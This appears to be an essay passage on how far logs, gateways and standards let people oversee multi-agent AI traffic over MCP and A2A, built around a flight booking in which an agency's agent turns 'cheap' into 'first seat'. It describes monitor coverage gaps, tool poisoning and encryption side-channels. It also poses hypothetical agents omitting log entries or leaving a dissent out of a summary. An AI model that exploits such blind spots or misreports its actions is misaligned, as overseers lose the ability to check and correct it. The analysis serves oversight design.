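09:01:40  agency to travel program: T1 completed, one file

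With the operator of the agency's platform
09:00:09  T1 arrives: "cheap flight to Oslo on Friday"
09:00:31  agency opens task T2 with airline: "first seat to Oslo on Friday"
09:01:36  T2 completed: business class, 640 euros, no refund
09:01:40  T1 completed

At the registry
09:00:06  travel program searches for "book a flight", gets three results
```

The travel program's log shows that the program passed on the request word for word, so it did not cause the mistake. The log does not show whether the agency or the airline did. The gateway's log has the same limit and less detail. Only the platform operator's log shows that the agency's agent changed "cheap" to "first seat". The registry recorded only a search, because the agents then contacted each other directly. Even with all four logs, an investigator would not know how the airline's agent used MCP to search its reservation system, because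 only the airline recorded that.

The employee and her employer can keep their two logs without anyone else's permission, much as banks archived their traders' instant messages. The platform operator can record what crosses its servers, although its contract with the agency may restrict what it reads. The registry's owner can log every search. An outside investigator needs consent from all these parties and the airline, or the legal power to demand their records.

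An investigator also has to decide how far to trust each log. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that an agent can produce useful data by recording itself but cannot prove to a third party that the record is accurate. The agency, for example, has an obvious reason to leave out the entry for 09:00:31.

### What gateways and logging standards record

Two gateways in the same position can record very different amounts. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes a product that carries all web traffic, including MCP and A2A, but can extract details only from MCP requests. An administrator can therefore allow an agent to use one MCP tool and forbid another, but cannot set similar rules based on the details of an A2A task.

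Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* shows the same difference in its list of log fields. For an MCP request, the log includes the method and the tool's name. For A2A traffic, it includes the web request and the registered agent that matched it, but Google lists no field for the task's number or state. In the booking, the employer would learn little more than that the travel program had contacted the agency. A separate Google product, Model Armor, can scan content for leaked data and hidden instructions, and it keeps its own logs.

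Google's gateway can also trace a request through several services. For busy systems, Google recommends tracing one request in 100 or one in 1,000 to limit the cost. That rate is enough to find out why a service is slow, but it will usually miss a single booking that went wrong. The agent's part of the trace will be missing unless an administrator gives the agent's account permission to export it.

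Kong, which sells software for managing web traffic, offers an add-on for A2A. According to Kong's *Observability and control layer for Agent-to-Agent protocol traffic*, the add-on records task numbers, method calls, message contents, task states and errors. An employer using it could read the words "cheap flight" in its own log.

A gateway can carry a protocol's traffic and still log very little about it, so buyers should check what it records. The open-source agentgateway, which has joined the Agentic AI Foundation, is an example. In *Overhaul of Agent Gateway supporting A2A, MCP, and Kubernetes Gateway API*, its maker, Solo.io, promised "deep MCP and A2A protocol awareness". But agentgateway's *Access logs* describes records of web, generative AI and MCP traffic and does not name A2A.

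Companies that combine logs from several products need those products to use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many monitoring products build on, is defining such names for AI systems. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers calls to models, the steps an agent takes and MCP, but does not list A2A. The agent conventions still have "Development" status. In June 2026 the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August, as Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*.

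Formal standards for AI logs are also unfinished. Leon Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (June 2026) that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart, EN 18229-1, was out for comment. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the European draft covers how to choose which events to log and what the organisation using the system needs to monitor. Both standards cover AI system events in general, so they would not by themselves let an employer read A2A messages.

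### How often a monitor can follow a whole task

A monitor that can read most messages may still be unable to follow most tasks from start to finish. Suppose a tool can read the protocols that carry 75 percent of messages, and a task takes three hops, from the travel program to the agency, from the agency to the airline's agent, and from that agent to the airline's reservation system. If each hop has a 75 percent chance of using a readable protocol, independently of the others, the tool can read all three in 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 42 percent of tasks. In another 42 percent it misses exactly one hop, which could be the one where "cheap" became "first seat".

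Tasks with more hops are harder to follow. The tool would read the whole chain in only 24 percent of five-hop tasks. To follow 90 percent of three-hop tasks, it would need to read 96.5 percent of messages.

In practice the hops are unlikely to be independent. Companies that work together often choose the same protocol, and a developer who builds several agents will probably use one software kit for all of them. If all three hops always used the same protocol, the tool would follow 75 percent of tasks. If each readable hop had a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, the figure would be 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 61 percent.

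Correlation can also make coverage worse. If no task had more than one unreadable hop, the unreadable hops would be spread over as many tasks as possible, and the tool would follow only 25 percent of tasks from start to finish. This is a realistic danger because agents use different protocols for different jobs. If each task consisted of one A2A handover and three MCP tool calls, each a single message, a tool that reads only MCP would read 75 percent of the messages but follow no task completely, because it would miss every handover from one company's agent to another's.

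These figures assume the tool has access to every hop. The employer's gateway lacks that access because messages between the agency and the airline never pass through it, so its coverage of the whole booking is zero no matter how many protocols it can read.

No published study appears to have measured how much agent traffic is readable to monitoring tools when agents use several protocols. The 75 percent figure is therefore an assumption, and nobody knows how strongly real hops are correlated. The nearest measurement, in Sohail's *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), covers only MCP. Sohail tested whether an outsider could check MCP servers for "tool poisoning", in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model. In June 2025, Sohail tried to reach 179 servers from two public registries and succeeded with 76.

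Of those 76 reachable servers, 63 (82.9 percent) required a login before listing their tools, and another 6 failed to complete the connection. Scanning from outside, Sohail could check only the remaining 7 (9 percent), and he found no poisoned tools on them.

The result depends heavily on the sample, because 56 of the 76 servers came from one commercial platform, Smithery, which requires a login for every server it hosts. Of the other 20 servers, 10 required a login and 7 were open. Still, the study separates an unreadable format from a lack of permission, two obstacles that were hard to tell apart on AIM. Sohail's scanner could read MCP, which is a public format, but he lacked permission to inspect the servers that required a login. The logins also protect the servers, and a customer with an account could inspect tools that an outsider could not.

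### What encryption leaves visible

A2A messages normally travel over encrypted web connections. A gateway can read them if the organisation has set up its agents to connect through it, but someone observing the network cannot. Some newer systems for carrying agent messages encrypt them end to end, so intermediaries cannot read them either. An employer would then have to record the messages inside the travel program, as a bank could record encrypted AIM chats on the trader's own computer.

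Observers can learn about an agent's task even when its traffic is encrypted. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, followed an A2A task on the assumption that outsiders could read none of its contents. The registry can identify the agent the client looked up, and the network operator can tell which two agents connected, when, how often, and roughly how much data they sent. If an airline's agent is known for rebooking flights, the connection alone suggests what the traveller wants.

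Dangol trained a classifier on this information and tested it on recorded A2A traffic between real agents. It identified the type of task six times as often as chance would, and could do so from the opening of an exchange. It failed on kinds of workflow missing from its training data. A safety monitor could use this technique to spot familiar patterns, but would probably overlook a new kind of misuse. It also could not distinguish a request for a cheap seat from a request for the first seat, because both would produce much the same traffic.

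This information is also useful to people with worse motives. In a live test, Dangol's observer used it to act before the agents finished their task, and beat them nearly every time. An airline ticket reseller watching the same kind of traffic might buy the last cheap seat as soon as it recognised a booking under way. Anyone allowed to monitor agents therefore needs rules on how to use what they learn.

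A few infrastructure companies can already see the traffic arriving at many MCP servers. Dangol found 1,424 MCP addresses in the public registry and traced 42 percent to Cloudflare, and 75 percent to Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together. Sohail's figure for Cloudflare was 85.5 percent, but this probably reflects the many Smithery servers in his sample. If all of those sit behind Cloudflare, as their shared domain suggests, then so do 9 of the other 20 servers, or 45 percent, which is close to Dangol's result. These companies see traffic to the servers they host or protect, but not everything the agents do elsewhere.

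### What one open format would and would not solve

A single open format would make monitoring much easier. Instant-messaging gateways needed a separate parser for each network, but with A2A one parser can read messages from any company's agents, as long as it handles both versions now in use. Developers can also share test messages to check whether their monitors miss any.

A published specification also helps outside researchers. The team that searched 36 million domains for Agent Cards could do so because A2A specifies where a card should be and what it should contain. *A2ABreak* (2026) analysed the specification, without needing any company's permission, to see whether attacks remain possible when every agent follows the rules.

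If a rule in a common standard such as A2A is unsafe, every agent that follows it has the same weakness, whereas a flaw in one of five rival protocols would affect only some agents. An open specification gives researchers a better chance of finding the flaw early, but companies then have to install the fix, and nobody can force all A2A users to upgrade on the same day.

Reading every message would still not show what the agents did, because A2A deliberately keeps each agent's tools and reasoning private from the others. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another for a financial risk assessment. It receives the answer "Low Risk" but cannot use the protocol to demand proof of which data the other agent examined. If the other agent had looked at the wrong company, a monitoring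 tool could store the answer correctly and still not detect the mistake.

Messages in ordinary language are also hard to monitor because much of their meaning may lie outside the text. Suppose the agency's agent asks the airline for a seat "on the usual terms", and the two agents agreed last month that this means a refundable ticket. The employer could read every word in the log of today's booking and still not know what her employee was entitled to. An open format could require a separate field for refunds, but its designers cannot anticipate every condition that agents might express in a sentence.

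### The case for a closed network

Some of these problems are easier to solve on a network with one operator. If the travel program, the agency and the airline all used agents on the same platform, its operator could give the booking one number, record all three hops in one format, and compare the employee's request with the final ticket. It could also suspend a misbehaving agent everywhere at once and require every agent to install a security update by a certain date.

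Google's gateway already gives a company some of this control over its own agents. By default, it blocks connections to tools and agents that the company has not registered. This leaves security staff with far fewer unknown agents to watch, though it may inconvenience an employee who wants to use a new travel agency. Xiong and colleagues consider a group of agents under one supervisor easier to oversee than a group of equals, because responsibility for each step is clearer.

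Outsiders, though, have to trust the operator's account of what happened. An operator that earns a commission on business-class tickets has little reason to look for bookings like this one, and may not welcome researchers who do. It may also put its commercial interests ahead of its customers' safety, as AOL did when it blocked Microsoft. The advantage also disappears when a task leaves the platform, for instance because the cheapest airline uses another one.

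A closed network is therefore probably better at stopping abuse that its operator wants to stop, while an open one makes it easier for others to check the operator. A closed network could offer both if it gave independent researchers access to its logs, with personal details removed. The technology allows this, but the operator would have to agree or be required to by law.

### Five protocols and six needs

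Besides logging messages, organisations overseeing agents may also want to decide who can join a group of agents, or when a person has to take over. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared five protocols, as they stood in June 2026, with six such needs. The protocols were MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Network Protocol and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

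| Need | MCP | A2A | Agent Communication Protocol | Agent Network Protocol | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | absent | partial | partial | absent | partial |
| Deliberation | absent | absent | partial | absent | absent |
| Voting | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Recorded dissent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Escalation to a human | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |
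| Audit and replay | partial | absent | absent | absent | partial |

No protocol fully met any of the needs, and none supported voting, recorded dissent or escalation to a human at all, although the paper's abstract mentions only voting and dissent. The partial marks reflect fairly weak support. For example, A2A received a partial mark for membership because agents publish cards that a directory can list, but it has no procedure for admitting an agent to a group or removing it.

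Kang and Diponegoro illustrate the gap with five agents deciding whether a computer system meets a company's rules. One agent objects that it has seen no evidence of encryption. A2A can carry that objection as text, but other software has no standard way to recognise it as a dissenting vote. An agent that summarises the discussion could leave the objection out, and the manager who reads the summary would not know that any agent had disagreed.

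The result depends a great deal on which needs the researchers chose and how strictly they defined them. They drew on parliamentary procedure, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's work on public debate, and Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources. Those are sensible models for agents that decide things together, but the travel program and the agency do not need to vote on a flight, and none of the five protocols was meant for voting. Committees also vote by email, even though email would fail most of the same test.

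Some of the marks are debatable even by the researchers' own criteria. MCP lets a server ask the user for information while a tool is running. Kang and Diponegoro do not count this as escalation, because the protocol does not specify when a risky decision must go to someone with authority. Under a looser definition, MCP would have received a partial mark, and A2A probably would have too, since an A2A task can stop to wait for authorisation.

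The marks for audit are less consistent. MCP got partial credit for keeping track of sessions and returning structured responses, while A2A got none, although an official extension adds IDs that link related requests. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) rated both as partially supporting observability, a related need. It noted that neither protocol has a built-in ID for a whole task involving several agents, which matters more to the employee with the wrong ticket than the lack of voting.

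Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that the needs they identify come from Western theories of organisation and that companies can build governance on top of a protocol. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, already keeps an audit log and controls which actions agents may take. But each company builds its own additions, so the employer's rules and records may not work with the agency's. A2A allows extensions that could fill the gaps, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed one for governance.

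### Proposals for a governable network of agents

Kühlewind and Birkholz, of Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, want to connect the separate logs without putting one company in charge. Each party would record its own actions. The travel program would attach an identifier to its request, the agency would copy it into its request to the airline, and the airline would store it with the booking. If the employee complained, an auditor could collect the records with that identifier and see where "cheap" disappeared. The design is meant for later investigations, not for stopping a booking under way.

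The plan works only if every company copies the identifier, keeps its records and hands them over. If each of the three companies had a 75 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the auditor would again get all the records in only 42 percent of cases. A law or contract binding all three companies would help more than a better format.

Digital signatures could make the records harder to alter. In the draft *AGTP-LOG* (2026), submitted to the IETF, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent cannot forge its own history. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for agents' logs. These drafts, like Kühlewind and Birkholz's, are early proposals that the IETF has not adopted as standards. A signed entry can still be false, so an auditor would still want to compare the agency's record with the airline's.

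Other researchers want to check agents before they start work. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, argue that an open network needs standard protocols, registration, vetting and governance because it lacks a closed system's single point of control. Sohail suggests that a public transparency log could let outsiders inspect MCP servers that still require logins. This would address the problem he ran into, provided the tools in the log matched those the server offered.

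Scientists who connect laboratories through MCP and A2A have a related concern. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking a proposed discovery has become harder than producing one, and calls for laboratories to record where data came from as soon as an instrument produces them. Such a record would give a scientist the evidence missing behind the "Low Risk" answer, though another laboratory might still have to repeat the experiment.

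*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of security layers that could work beneath A2A, MCP or a later protocol. Each agent would carry a signed identity card naming its developer, its software, its operator and the setting in which it runs. The organisations that supply its skills and tools would sign for them, so an agent could not just invent abilities on its card. Each agent would also sign a log of its actions. Zou and colleagues have published the design, but not yet the detailed proofs or performance tests.

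Their most useful idea for the flight booking is a limit on delegated permissions. The employee could authorise an economy ticket for at most 200 euros. The agency's agent could pass on a tighter limit, such as 150 euros, but not a looser one. If the airline's agent checked the signed limit, it would have to refuse to issue a 640-euro business-class ticket, and nobody would need to reconstruct the mistake from four companies' logs. The limit would not prevent the booking of a cheap economy ticket to the wrong airport unless the employee had also specified the airport.
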